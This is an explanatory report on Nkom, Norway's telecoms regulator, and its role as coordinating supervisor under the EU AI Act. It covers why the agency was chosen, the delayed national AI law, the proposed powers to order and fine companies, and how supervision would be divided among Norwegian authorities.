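# Nkom, the Norwegian Communications Authority, as Norway's supervisor under the EU AI Act

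## What Nkom is, what its AI role means and why it was chosen

The Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom) is Norway's regulator of telecoms and post. In March 2025 the government chose it to coordinate supervision under the EU's AI Act in Norway and to be the country's point of contact with EU bodies. Nkom has been preparing since then but cannot yet enforce the Act because Norway is still working on the national law that would bring the rules into force, as *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reported in November.

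### A telecoms regulator that already inspects products

Nkom answers to the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance (DFD) and, in postal matters, to the Ministry of Transport. It has its head office in Lillesand, on the south coast, and smaller offices in Oslo, Bergen, Trondheim and Lødingen. It had an average of 179 employees in 2025. Firms in the sector pay for most of its work through taxes and fees, up to a sum fixed each year in the state budget.

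Nkom assigns radio frequencies and telephone numbers, monitors what telecoms operators charge and offer consumers, and supervises the running of the .no internet domain. It is also the authority for electronic trust services and helps set requirements for suppliers of electronic identity. It had just taken on responsibility for data centres when the state's agency for public and financial management, DFØ, examined it as a candidate for the AI role. DFØ's *Governance structure for the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the study behind the government's choice.

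Nkom also carries out market surveillance of radio, terminal and network equipment, which means it checks that products on sale meet the legal requirements and acts when they do not. Its inspectors look at whether the manufacturer has assessed the equipment against the European requirements, documented the result and labelled the product correctly. The AI Act relies on the same procedure, and this overlap was the main reason Nkom was chosen.

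### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act entered into force in the EU in August 2024. DFØ classed it as "fairly clearly a product safety regulation". The Act mostly places duties on those who make and sell AI systems, and gives few rights to the people those systems affect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, focuses more on individuals' rights.

The duties under the Act grow with the risk. The Act bans the highest-risk practices, such as social scoring and the manipulation of vulnerable groups. High-risk systems must meet strict requirements for testing, documentation and follow-up. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the main duty is openness, so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Spell checkers, image filters and the AI in computer games face no specific requirements. These examples come from Nkom's summary of the law, reproduced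 in Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, including large language models.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety part of a product, such as a medical device, that is covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Or it may fall under Annex III, which lists uses by area, including education and employment. Nobody knows how many systems the two groups contain. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that 5–15% of AI systems in the EU would be high-risk. DFØ cited later surveys with higher figures. In one, a third of start-ups expected their own systems to qualify. In a 2023 review of more than 100 AI solutions, 18% were classified as high-risk and about 40% could not be classified. This uncertainty matters for Nkom because the number of high-risk systems largely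 determines how much there is to supervise.

Most of the requirements fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market, and some fall on the deployer, the business or public body that uses it. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the requirements. It can then give the system the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Providers usually do the assessment themselves, though some systems need an outside assessor. Market surveillance authorities later check that the provider has put the system in the right risk class, that deployers use it properly and that somebody is dealing with changes and new risks.

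The Act has existing product regulators supervise AI in their own fields instead of creating a single AI regulator in each country. The Commission's original proposal and the European Parliament's version both included a "national supervisory authority", but the final text follows the Council of the EU, which wanted more flexibility. In Norway, DFØ counted at least twelve bodies that would take on AI, some of which had given it little thought when DFØ interviewed them. Someone has to coordinate these bodies so that they apply the Act consistently.

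### The coordinating role

The definition of Nkom's role is in DFD's *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 2 2025* (2025), a letter of 27 June 2025 that added money and assignments to the ministry's yearly instructions to the agency. As national coordinating market surveillance authority, Nkom is to:

- contribute to a uniform understanding and practice of the AI rules among the national authorities;
- help the other market surveillance authorities to settle particularly complex technical or legal questions;
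- give guidance on how to set up and carry out AI supervision, and lend its own experts to other authorities when they need them;
- assign responsibility for cases that do not naturally belong to any existing authority, or where the sector is unclear, and supervise such cases itself if necessary.

The ministry introduced the list with "among other things", so it is not exhaustive, but three of the four tasks it names are forms of help. Only the last involves deciding who does what, and it covers only cases that don't clearly belong to any one authority. None of the four lets Nkom overrule a sector authority that interprets the Act differently.

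The ministry took most of these tasks from DFØ's study but left out one of its suggestions, that the coordinator should make sure somebody supervises when the responsible authority is unable or unwilling to act, or lacks the skills. The letter covers a lack of skills, through advice and borrowed experts, but has no explicit provision for a sector authority that has the responsibility and the skills but gives AI a low priority.

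Nkom's second role is single point of contact, which means it represents Norway in the relevant forums and passes information between Norwegian authorities and EU bodies. The two roles are easy to confuse, and DFØ used "coordinating market surveillance authority" as its own term for the contact point, but their legal basis differs. The AI Act requires each member state to name one of its market surveillance authorities as single point of contact, whereas the ministry itself instructed Nkom to carry out the four coordinating tasks.

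Nkom would also do ordinary supervision in its own field, which is separate from both roles. For example, it would inspect AI built into radio equipment. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency would inspect AI in a medical device, and Nkom would assist if that agency could not resolve, for example, a technical question about the model. Nkom's coordination covers only AI. The Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection, an older coordinator with a similar title, is the liaison office for market surveillance of products in general and helps authorities share experience.

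### Four candidates

DFØ received the assignment in early 2024 and delivered its report in August. A working group from several ministries had by then recommended a two-level system, with one coordinating body and a set of sector authorities, and had advised building on an existing agency. DFØ read the legislation and interviewed people in government and industry. The Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digdir) helped it interpret the Act and contact other countries. This was a little awkward because Digdir was one of the candidates, but DFØ took responsibility for the conclusions, which did not favour Digdir.

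The other candidates were Nkom, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority (Datatilsynet) and a new body. DFØ arrived at these four partly by looking at other countries. Spain had set up a new agency, Denmark had picked its digitalisation agency, Luxembourg had given the coordinating role to its data protection commission, and the Netherlands was expected to choose its counterpart to Nkom. DFØ compared the four on how well they fitted the purpose of the Act, their independence from politicians, possible role conflicts, expertise, cost, and how easily the arrangement could be set up and later changed.

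A new body did well on several of these. The government could have designed it around the Act and given it exactly the independence required. It would also have had no older duties to favour. DFØ saw it as a real weakness of the Norwegian system that agencies often put their own sector's tasks ahead of coordination. But a new body would have taken money and time to set up, and it would have been hard to recruit AI specialists for an organisation whose workload nobody could estimate. The coordinating unit would probably have been too small at first to justify its own administration. Choosing a town would probably have been slow too, given Norway's rules on where to locate new state jobs. DFØ advised against a new body. The advice seems sound for 2024, since almost every objection stemmed from uncertainty about the size of the job, but the objections should weaken as the size becomes clearer.

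Datatilsynet had the most relevant experience of introducing a large EU law, having supervised the GDPR since 2018. It had also run a regulatory sandbox for AI, a scheme in which the authority guides firms while they develop new systems. But it had only about 60 full-time positions, its own annual report described it as under-resourced, and it knew little about product safety or technical standards. DFØ's main objection was that interviewees from industry, the health sector and elsewhere doubted that an authority known for defending privacy would give due weight to innovation and other interests.

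This is the weakest part of DFØ's reasoning. DFØ called the doubts "justified or not" and pointed out that the AI Act names data protection authorities as possible supervisors of some sensitive systems, such as biometrics in law enforcement. Firms' expectations of bias are not evidence that Datatilsynet is biased, though they do bear on whether firms would cooperate. Those expectations would not have ruled Datatilsynet out if it had not also been short of staff and product experience.

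The case against Digdir is stronger. Digdir had about 380 employees, published guidance on responsible AI and was used to working across the public sector. But it builds and runs national digital services, which will probably come to contain AI. Digdir would then be a provider under the Act while coordinating the authorities that supervise providers. DFØ considered letting another authority inspect Digdir's services and found that this might undermine Digdir's standing as coordinator. Digdir's job of promoting digitalisation added to the conflict. It also had little experience of supervision outside one separate unit, which enforces accessibility rules for websites and other ICT. Denmark accepted a similar combination of roles, so the conflict did not necessarily rule Digdir out. But the conflict would have been permanent, whereas an agency can make up for missing expertise by hiring.

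That left Nkom, whose advantage was its experience of product supervision. It knew the EU's product rules, had used sanctions against firms that broke them, and took part in standardisation work. DFØ expected that Nkom could in principle start supervising as soon as the function existed. But Nkom dealt mainly with telecoms companies and had limited experience with organisations that use AI, especially municipalities. It also had little practice with sandboxes, and it was taking on new responsibilities for data centres, and possibly for the EU's Digital Services Act, at the same time. Hiring specialists in Lillesand might take longer than in a larger city, although the nearby University of Agder teaches technology and AI. Funding was also a question, because fees that suit large telecoms firms might be unfair to the much more varied businesses under the AI Act.

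Ministers can instruct both Nkom and Digdir in most matters, so neither had an advantage in independence. DFØ did not regard this power as an obstacle for Nkom, because it read the AI Act as requiring moderate independence, about the same as product safety law already requires of Nkom and less than the GDPR requires of Datatilsynet.

### Do the reasons support the choice?

DFØ wrote that none of the four options was ideal, so the outcome depended on which task it gave the most weight. It decided that the core of the role over time would be supervision and the coordination that goes with it. Nkom is the natural choice among the existing agencies on that premise.

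The premise fits less well with DFØ's own forecast. DFØ expected the work in the first few years to be mostly information and guidance, with little supervision, much as Datatilsynet had found with the GDPR. Nkom was weakest at guiding the public sector and AI users, which was where the other two agencies were strongest. DFØ therefore proposed that all three cooperate on guidance and on the sandbox. This is reasonable, but it means that DFØ recommended Nkom with substantial support, and the arrangement depends on the three agencies agreeing how to divide the work in a field where, as DFØ noted, all of them wanted a part.

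A second gap is that DFØ left for later study the question of who should supervise Annex III systems, which are high-risk because of where they are used. These systems are the most likely to lack an experienced supervisor and end up with the coordinator, and they include systems in fields such as education, about which a telecoms regulator knows little. Experience of inspecting radio equipment is good preparation for supervising AI inside regulated products, but it is much less clear how far it helps with a system that grades pupils. DFØ also recommended Nkom without returning to its own warning that existing agencies tend to put their sector tasks first.

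Even so, the other candidates were no better. Datatilsynet would have faced the same unfamiliar sectors with a third as many staff, and Digdir would have had to learn supervision while managing a conflict of roles. Nkom was a defensible choice among imperfect agencies under uncertainty, which is roughly how DFØ presented it. DFØ advised the government to reassess the arrangement after perhaps three to five years, and to consider then whether to gather AI supervision, possibly along with supervision under other EU laws, in one place.

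### The decision of 26 March 2025

The government followed the main recommendation. On 26 March 2025, the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's press release *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025) named Nkom as both national coordinating supervisory authority and single point of contact. Norsk akkreditering, the national accreditation body, received the corresponding role under the AI Act. Digdir was to house a new national centre for AI, KI Norge ("AI Norway"), with the AI sandbox as one of its main tools. DFØ had proposed the sandbox as a joint project of the three agencies, and they do share the work, but the sandbox sits within Digdir.

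The press release did not mention the later review that DFØ had advised. According to the release, Karianne Tung, then the minister responsible, planned to send out a draft law before the summer and aimed for it to take effect from late summer 2026.

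## When Nkom's powers take effect and what they would be

Nkom cannot yet fine a company for breaking the AI Act or order it to change an AI system. Before it can, the Act has to become part of the EEA Agreement, the treaty that brings Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein into the EU's internal market, and the Norwegian parliament has to pass a national law, the KI-loven. Neither step was complete in November 2026.

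### Designation, incorporation and a national act

The government's choice of Nkom in March 2025 was a decision internal to the state. It allows the ministry to give Nkom money and assignments, and it lets other authorities know which agency to contact. It places no duties on companies and gives Nkom no new powers over them, because a Norwegian authority needs a basis in statute before it can give private parties orders or fine them.

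The EU and the three EEA countries take decisions together in the EEA Joint Committee. Once the committee adds an EU law to the EEA Agreement, the Norwegian state must have the same rules in its own law. In a memo on the AI Act last updated in December 2024, which appears in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, the ministry wrote that Norway will make a reservation under Article 103 of the agreement, so the committee's decision cannot bind it until parliament consents. The ministry's reasons were that Norway has to change its laws and that the Act affects budgets and the organisation of the state.

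Norway can change the Act only through adaptation texts, which are passages in the committee's decision that fit an EU law to the EEA. The ministry expected to need them for the powers that the Act gives to EU bodies, and for police and justice matters, which the EEA Agreement does not cover. Its starting point was that the Act's provisions on law enforcement and criminal procedure fall outside the agreement, but it wanted to examine whether they might apply through the Schengen cooperation instead. The Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions, and on the ministry's reading, incorporation alone might not bring that ban to Norway.

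The national act would bind companies and public bodies. An EU regulation applies directly in the member states, but Norway has to put it into its own law first, as the Norwegian Medical Association told its committees in Legeforeningen's *Høring* (2025). TEK Norge's *Høringssvar*, from the industry body, says the draft KI-loven would simply make the EU regulation apply as Norwegian law. The draft mainly adds rules on matters the Act leaves to each country, such as who supervises and how appeals work. It also lets the government fill in details later by regulation. The welfare administration supported this in Nav's *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), because the details can follow as experience grows. Some questions about Nkom's powers may therefore stay open even after parliament has passed the act.

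### The timetable

The ministry sent out the draft on 30 June 2025, with comments due by 30 September. The same consultation covered ratification of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, and Norway's national human rights institution (NIM) welcomed both proposals in *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025). The government planned to present a bill in spring 2026 and to have the law in force from late summer. Norway would then have been roughly in step with the EU, where most of the Act was due to apply from August 2026. The ministry had written in its memo that it would prioritise rapid implementation to avoid a mismatch with EU rules.

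The government later changed that plan. Karianne Tung, then still the minister, gave the revised version to the news agency NTB, and Digi.no published it on 2 August 2026. The government would consult in autumn 2026 on the EU's recent amendments to the Act and had an "ambition" to present a bill in spring 2027. Tung added that progress depended on the talks with the EU about adapting and incorporating the Act.

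The ministry kept to its autumn date and opened the consultation on 30 October 2026, as Teige reported. Norway's new minister of digitalisation, Torgeir Micaelsen, was in office by 9 October (Funderud, 2026, *Nye KI-regler*). He was still minister on 2 November, when the government invited the public to help shape a new AI policy (Rognsvåg, 2026, *Ber om dine innspill til norsk KI-politikk*).

Incorporation is harder to date. Digi.no reported in August, citing the parliament's EU newsletter from June, that the timing still seemed unclear. The October consultation deals with what the Norwegian law should contain and leaves existing rules as they are, so it does not settle the timing. The spring 2027 date therefore depends on negotiations that Norway does not control. Parliament could in principle pass a national AI law before incorporation, but the government has tied its bill to the talks.

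### The EU has postponed its own rules

The EU adopted the amendments, known as the digital omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026, and they took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. They keep the Act's risk-based structure and mostly change deadlines. The table compares the dates in the ministry's 2024 memo with the current ones, which come from the law firm VdA and from Digi.no.

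| Rules | Earlier EU date | Current EU date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Providers' marking of AI-generated content | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| A national regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
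| High-risk systems by area of use (Annex III) | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement makes Norway's delay less serious. Most of the supervision will probably concern the requirements for high-risk systems, which no EU country can enforce yet either. Norway first planned to introduce a bill in spring and have the law in force by late summer. If the same interval holds in 2027, KI-loven will take effect only a few months before the Annex III rules start to apply in the EU. Another year's delay would push it past that date.

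The amendments will also have to go into the EEA Agreement, because the EU marked them as relevant to the EEA on the title page of Europa-Parlamentet og Rådet's *Digital omnibus om kunstig intelligens* (2026), the Danish version of the text. The ministry needed a further consultation because the amendments came after the draft of June 2025. Micaelsen presented them as helping businesses by simplifying requirements and giving more room to test products. But according to Teige, the ministry's consultation paper gives as background that technical standards, guidance and arrangements for national supervision were all taking longer than expected.

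### What applies in the meantime

Tung told NTB that AI is still regulated in Norway despite the delay. Data protection law, the penal code and the copyright act apply to AI as they do to other technology. According to Digi.no, the main consequence of the delay is that the AI-specific rules will reach Norway later.

That is accurate, but none of the three laws Tung named requires a developer to place a system in a risk class and document that it meets a set of technical requirements before it goes on sale, as the AI Act does. This difference is mostly theoretical for now, since the EU has postponed those requirements. The current gap is in the bans and the transparency duties. The EU has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, but Funderud reported in October 2026 that a coming ban on using AI to interpret employees' emotions, which has exceptions, had yet to take effect in Norway.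 Norwegian data protection law may already stop some employers from doing this, but the AI Act's ban does not yet bind them.

Norwegian companies must still follow the Act when their systems are for use in the EU. An Oslo firm that runs a customer service chatbot in Sweden must make sure users there know they are dealing with a machine, but the Act does not require it to do the same for users in Norway. Nkom can explain these rules to the firm but cannot enforce them. An exporter may therefore have to deal with a foreign authority about its AI system before it has to deal with Nkom.

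### Who would supervise general-purpose models

In the EU, the European Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. This complicates incorporation because Norway is not a member of the EU and the Commission does not normally exercise authority over companies there. The ministry wrote in its memo that the Joint Committee's decision would need adaptation text on this point, but it did not propose who should hold the powers in Norway.

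In several other fields, the EEA countries have given corresponding powers to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which monitors their compliance with the agreement. Doing the same here would be a natural solution, but the authority would need unusual expertise. The Commission can appoint independent experts when it evaluates a model. Europalov's summary of the detailed EU rules describes how the Commission must assess the experts' independence and how the model's provider can object to them. A small authority could hardly duplicate this arrangement for three countries, so it would probably have to rely on the Commission's work whatever its formal powers. The choice of authority is still open, and the March 2025 decision does not give these powers to Nkom.

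Nkom would still deal with the models indirectly, through the systems built on them. In its answer to the 2025 consultation, Nkom (2025) gave the example of a provider that builds a language model such as ChatGPT into a system and adapts it to a use listed in Annex III. That provider takes on the duties for high-risk systems, and a national authority can check whether it meets them. But when one company has developed both the model and the system, the Act gives an EU-level body the supervisor's powers over the system as well. The ministry regarded this as a transfer of authority that also needs adaptation text. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, the 2026 amendments clarify the division of competence between supervisory authorities, so the negotiators may have to revisit that division.

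### Orders and fines

The ministry asked for views on eight points in its 2025 draft, most of them about enforcement and supervision, and Nkom answered all eight. The draft would give the supervising authorities, including Nkom, three main powers. They could order a company to correct a breach, add a coercive fine (*tvangsmulkt*) to pressure it until it complies, and impose an administrative fine (*overtredelsesgebyr*) for a breach that has already happened. Under the AI Act, the largest administrative fines, for breaking the bans, can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

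Nkom considered coercive fines especially useful when a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights requires a company to comply at once, and when a company has shown itself unwilling or unable to follow an order. Nkom found the proposed provision flexible enough to cover all the duties in the Act and did not ask for exceptions.

Nkom also wrote that in the first phase after the law takes effect it would concentrate on guidance and information rather than on fines of either kind. This fits DFØ's forecast of little supervision in the early years, and it is sensible while neither companies nor authorities have any practice to go by. But Nkom did not rule out fines in this phase. A company that ignored an order about a dangerous system in the first month would fit Nkom's own description of when a coercive fine is needed.

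Administrative fines would also apply to public bodies. The ministry reasoned that breaches by public authorities can seriously affect people's fundamental rights. Nkom agreed and added that public and private bodies should be treated equally. Fines put less pressure on public bodies, though, because the money stays within the state when one state agency fines another, and residents bear the cost when an agency fines a municipality. The publicity and the order to correct the fault may matter more than the amount of the fine.

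The ministry had not decided whether the power to fine should lapse after a certain time. Nkom noted that some breaches can do irreversible harm, which is a reason against any time limit, but that a limit would give companies predictability and encourage authorities to act promptly. It proposed no number of years and asked the ministry to coordinate the limit with other digital legislation. In *Fra forordning til etterlevelse*, Juristforbundet, the Norwegian lawyers' association, made legal safeguards in the use of sanctions one of its main demands.

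### Criminal penalties

The ministry did not want criminal penalties in the KI-loven. Nkom asked for a closer assessment, without endorsing or opposing the ministry's position. It argued that criminal penalties show how serious a breach is, for instance when somebody uses a banned system to manipulate vulnerable people. They also fall on individuals. Responsibility can become unclear in a large organisation, and the threat of prison may influence a manager more than a fine that the company pays. But Nkom also warned that fear of prosecution could make developers too cautious to explore useful technology.

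The point about individuals seems to be the strongest, especially for public bodies, where fines are weakest. But there is also a good case for waiting. Many of the Act's requirements depend on technical standards that are late, and it would be hard to justify prosecuting a person for misjudging a requirement that the authorities are still learning to interpret. The clear bans are better candidates for criminal penalties than the detailed duties for high-risk systems. Nkom's choice of example suggests this distinction, but Nkom does not make it explicitly. In any case, the penal code continues to apply to conduct that is already a crime.

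### Appeals and independence

In Norway, a company that disagrees with an agency's decision can normally appeal to the ministry above that agency. The DFD proposed that no ministry would hear appeals against the supervisors' decisions under the AI Act. Nkom supported this as a way to secure enough independence. It also backed letting the government organise appeals by regulation, possibly by sending them to a planned appeals board for electronic communications.

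Digdir, which builds national digital services, answers to the same ministry as Nkom. If Nkom fined Digdir and Digdir appealed to the ministry, the ministry would have to judge a dispute between two of its own agencies. An appeals board avoids that, but a board for telecoms cases would also need people who understand AI in schools and workplaces.

The ministry saw no need for further rules on the supervisors' own independence, because Article 70 of the Act already requires them to work independently and the Act would apply as Norwegian law. Nkom agreed, but it answers to the ministry and so is not the best judge of whether it is independent enough from it. The Norwegian Consumer Council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), insisted that both the supervisor and the appeals body must be independent. Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet (2025), the equality and anti-discrimination ombud, was concerned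 that the law relies heavily on companies regulating and certifying themselves. This reliance makes the supervisor more important, since its inspections may be the first outside check on a system.

The ministry's argument is legally sound if Article 70 enters Norwegian law unchanged. In practice, the ministry would still set Nkom's budget and goals each year, and could use these to influence how much AI supervision takes place without instructing anyone in a particular case.

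### Offshore installations

The ministry also asked whether the KI-loven should apply on the continental shelf, where Norway's oil and gas fields lie. Norway does not have full sovereignty there. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it has rights to explore and exploit natural resources and can extend its laws to related activity, as it has done with the petroleum act and the electronic communications act.

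Nkom assumed that KI-loven should cover the Norwegian continental shelf but wanted the ministry to examine the question more closely. It warned that without a provision extending the law to the shelf, operators could use high-risk AI offshore without meeting the safety requirements that apply on land.

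## Which authority would supervise which AI system

The draft KI-loven of June 2025 would divide supervision among many authorities and give Nkom about half of the areas in Annex III. The ministry received just under 150 responses to the draft, Tung told NTB in August 2026. The ministry can still change this division in the bill, and the government could adjust it later by regulation.

### The proposed division

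The table follows the account that Nkom gave in its consultation response.

| High-risk AI system | Proposed supervisor |
|---|---|
| Safety parts of products such as machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, cableways and medical devices (Annex I, section A) | The authority that already inspects the product |
| Law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; justice and democratic processes (Annex III) | Datatilsynet, if these parts of the Act are EEA-relevant |
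| Biometrics used in those same areas (Annex III) | Datatilsynet, on the same condition |
| Systems that regulated financial institutions sell or use | Finanstilsynet, the financial supervisory authority |
| Critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services (Annex III) | Nkom |

The AI Act limited the ministry's choice for most entries in the table. It assigns product cases to the authority that already inspects the product, although a country may choose another. For financial institutions, the default is the financial supervisor. For police, border and justice systems, the Act requires a data protection authority or an equally independent body. It has no such rule for schools or workplaces, so the ministry chose Nkom for these, unless the government decides otherwise.

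Nkom's list does not include biometric systems used outside policing, borders and justice, such as face recognition that a shop uses to spot people it has banned. Nav described Nkom's share as the remaining areas of Annex III, so Nkom would presumably supervise the shop's system, even though Datatilsynet enforces the privacy rules on biometric data.

The condition in Datatilsynet's rows could also change the division considerably. If Norway and the EU conclude that the AI Act's police and justice provisions fall outside the EEA Agreement, Datatilsynet will have nothing to supervise in those areas under the KI-loven unless parliament adopts the same rules nationally.

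### The bans and the transparency duties

The table covers only high-risk systems. In its response, Nkom goes through the division area by area but does not name an authority for the banned practices or the transparency duties.

Market surveillance authorities enforce the bans under the Act, but it is unclear which of them would do so in Norway. A bank's supervisor could handle a case about the bank. Nkom would probably handle most other cases, because it has the task of taking those that don't clearly belong to any authority. This is an inference from Nkom's coordinating role, and the bill should settle the question.

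The ban on using AI to read employees' emotions, which Funderud reported as still to come in Norway, touches the areas of three authorities. Nkom's proposed areas include employment, Datatilsynet handles personal data such as the recordings of employees, and Arbeidstilsynet, the labour inspection authority, oversees the working environment. An employee who wants to complain could reasonably contact any of the three.

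*KI-merking* (Yuan, 2026) distinguishes two transparency duties: the provider must technically mark AI content, and the organisation using the system must inform the public. The marking can disappear when people edit and share the content. A supervisor who finds an unmarked AI image on a municipality's website would have to work out whether the provider never marked it or somebody removed the marking later, and whether the municipality should have told its readers anyway. Nkom is well placed to investigate the technical part, but the organisations that publish such images are in every sector.

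These gaps matter because the bans and most of the transparency duties already apply in the EU, but the high-risk requirements do not. If the KI-loven takes effect before the high-risk requirements do, the first Norwegian cases will concern the rules whose supervision is least clearly divided among the authorities.

### Six cases

Nkom would supervise a tool that ranks job applicants, because recruitment is on the Annex III list. Nkom would check whether the provider had managed the risks, used suitable training data and documented the tool, and whether the employer had a competent person overseeing the tool.

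Datatilsynet would also have authority over the tool's use because it processes applicants' personal data. It could ask whether the employer has a legal basis for this and has informed the applicants, and whether the tool rejects people without real human involvement, which the GDPR restricts. DFD's *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025*, a supplement to the ministry's instructions to the authority, recognises the close link between the AI Act and the GDPR. Datatilsynet could stop the employer from using the tool even if Nkom found its documentation in order.

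As NIM explained, Article 77 of the AI Act also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights demand the documentation the Act requires. If that is not enough, they may ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a test of the system. Datatilsynet could use these powers in a case handled by Nkom if Norway puts it on the list of such bodies. The equality ombud, Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet, wanted that list to be public, and Forbrukerrådet asked the ministry to name the bodies quickly. With a public list, a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination could see which bodies have these powers.

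Finanstilsynet would supervise a bank's credit scoring system, which Annex III covers because it assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act limits Finanstilsynet's role to systems directly connected with financial services, so Nkom would supervise the same bank's recruitment tool.

Responsibility is less clear when the bank buys its scoring model from a software company. The proposal covers systems that financial institutions use as well as those they sell, which may bring the vendor under Finanstilsynet's supervision. But the vendor may also sell the model to a telecoms operator that runs credit checks on new customers, and Nkom would supervise that use. If the model's training data is faulty, both authorities would be investigating the same problem.

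According to Europalov, the Act's ban on live police face recognition in public places has exceptions for purposes such as fighting terrorism. Using face recognition to search stored images afterwards is a high-risk use, and Datatilsynet would supervise it if the EEA condition holds.

On 21 November 2025 the Ministry of Justice separately proposed changes to the police databases act to regulate after-the-fact identification, according to the response from KK-utvalget, the committee that oversees police interception of communications. Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet (2026) wanted the requirement for prior approval in the statute itself and error rates reported. Tekna (2026), a union for graduates in science and technology, objected that the security service, PST, could use the technology in preventive work without prior approval and without reporting to Datatilsynet.

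Tekna's objection is serious because preventive work has vague thresholds and weaker safeguards than a criminal investigation. The AI Act may not cover this work, since it exempts systems used exclusively for national security. Datatilsynet would then not supervise the uses that are hardest for outsiders to observe.

**AI in a medical device.** The Norwegian Medical Products Agency would supervise products such as software that looks for tumours in X-ray images. This is the easiest of the six cases to assign, because the agency already knows the product and its manufacturer.

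Legal researchers at the University of Oslo pointed out that the Act's rights to information and to an explanation, in Articles 26(11) and 86, do not cover Annex I systems. A person refused a loan by a bank that relied on a high-risk system can demand an explanation under the AI Act, but a patient whose treatment depended on X-ray software cannot. The patient would have to rely on health law and data protection law, which other authorities enforce.

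If a company adapts a language model to grade pupils' work, the system falls under education in Annex III and Nkom would supervise it. A chatbot that only helps pupils practise French would normally have to meet just the transparency duties. A municipality that uses a general chatbot for grading can itself become the provider, with all of a provider's duties, even if it has written no code.

The underlying model would have a different supervisor, which Norway has yet to choose. In the EU, the Commission supervises such models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate them, restrict access to them and fine their providers. Nav found it unclear how supervision and sanctions would work if a Norwegian public body developed a general-purpose model, a case that may become relevant. Datatilsynet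 would supervise how the school handles pupils' data.

No sector authority is responsible for a companion chatbot for lonely adults, which is neither a regulated product nor on the Annex III list. Its provider must still make clear that the user is talking to a machine, and must not manipulate vulnerable people. Nkom's coordinating role allows it to assign the case to another authority or handle it itself. Forbrukertilsynet, the consumer authority, might also act under marketing law if the advertising misled customers.

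### Expertise in one place or in many

Nkom's main doubt about the division was whether many authorities could realistically build up the necessary expertise. Article 70 requires every market surveillance authority to have permanent access to enough staff with a thorough understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and the relevant standards. Nkom warned that the authorities might compete for the same recruits, and suggested gathering somewhat more of the expertise at Nkom, especially in the early phase.

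Nkom also said it would find it hard to coordinate supervision if the sector authorities responsible for inspections lacked the capacity or skills to do them. It could lend them experts, but a few specialists cannot replace the inspectors those authorities lack. Nkom therefore asked for sufficient resources for itself and the sector authorities, however the government divides supervision between them.

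Nkom has an interest in this argument, because the agency would grow if the government accepted it, but its position was fairly restrained. It acknowledged that established sector authorities have legitimacy and know their industries, and it was open to taking over product cases mainly if those authorities thought a more central arrangement would work better. It also admitted that it has traditionally had no supervisory role in education, working life or social services, and asked the ministry to look more closely at Annex III once the other authorities had responded.

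TEK Norge went further and wanted Nkom to supervise all of Annex III. It gave the example of a company with one platform for recruitment, credit assessment and biometric identification. Under the draft, the company might have to deal with Nkom, Finanstilsynet and Datatilsynet, each with its own reading of the same requirements. A large company can pay lawyers to sort this out, but a start-up may not be able to. TEK Norge also feared that companies would look for the most lenient supervisor. That seems a smaller risk, because the supervisor depends on the system's purpose, so a company cannot simply choose one.

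Giving Nkom all of Annex III would also conflict with the Act's requirement that the supervisor be independent in police, border and justice cases. Ministers can instruct Nkom in most matters, so it would probably not qualify without a change in its status. If those areas are excluded, TEK Norge's model differs from the draft mainly in finance, where the argument for Finanstilsynet is strong because it already examines how banks assess risk.

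Nav accepted the division but wanted a stronger coordinator and a fuller discussion of what coordination means. It feared that the 12 or more supervisory bodies involved would develop different practices. It suggested that the ministry consider letting Nkom instruct the sector authorities, and said Nkom should be able to settle doubtful cases and establish practice. Nav has a direct interest in clear answers because it may provide systems that assess people's right to benefits, which Nkom would supervise.

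A general power of instruction would be hard to combine with the rest of the system. The sector authorities answer to different ministries, the AI Act requires each of them to work independently, and Datatilsynet has a particularly strong claim to independence under the GDPR. A narrower power to decide how everyone should interpret the Act, without directing individual cases, would address much of Nav's concern. Nav also asked for a fixed date for evaluating the arrangement. Setting one would take little effort and would be useful because so many respondents are guessing how the work will turn out.

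Juristforbundet supported having a coordinator but wanted Datatilsynet, Arbeidstilsynet and Finanstilsynet closely involved. Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet said that supervisors need to know about bias and discrimination law, which product inspectors and AI engineers don't necessarily know.

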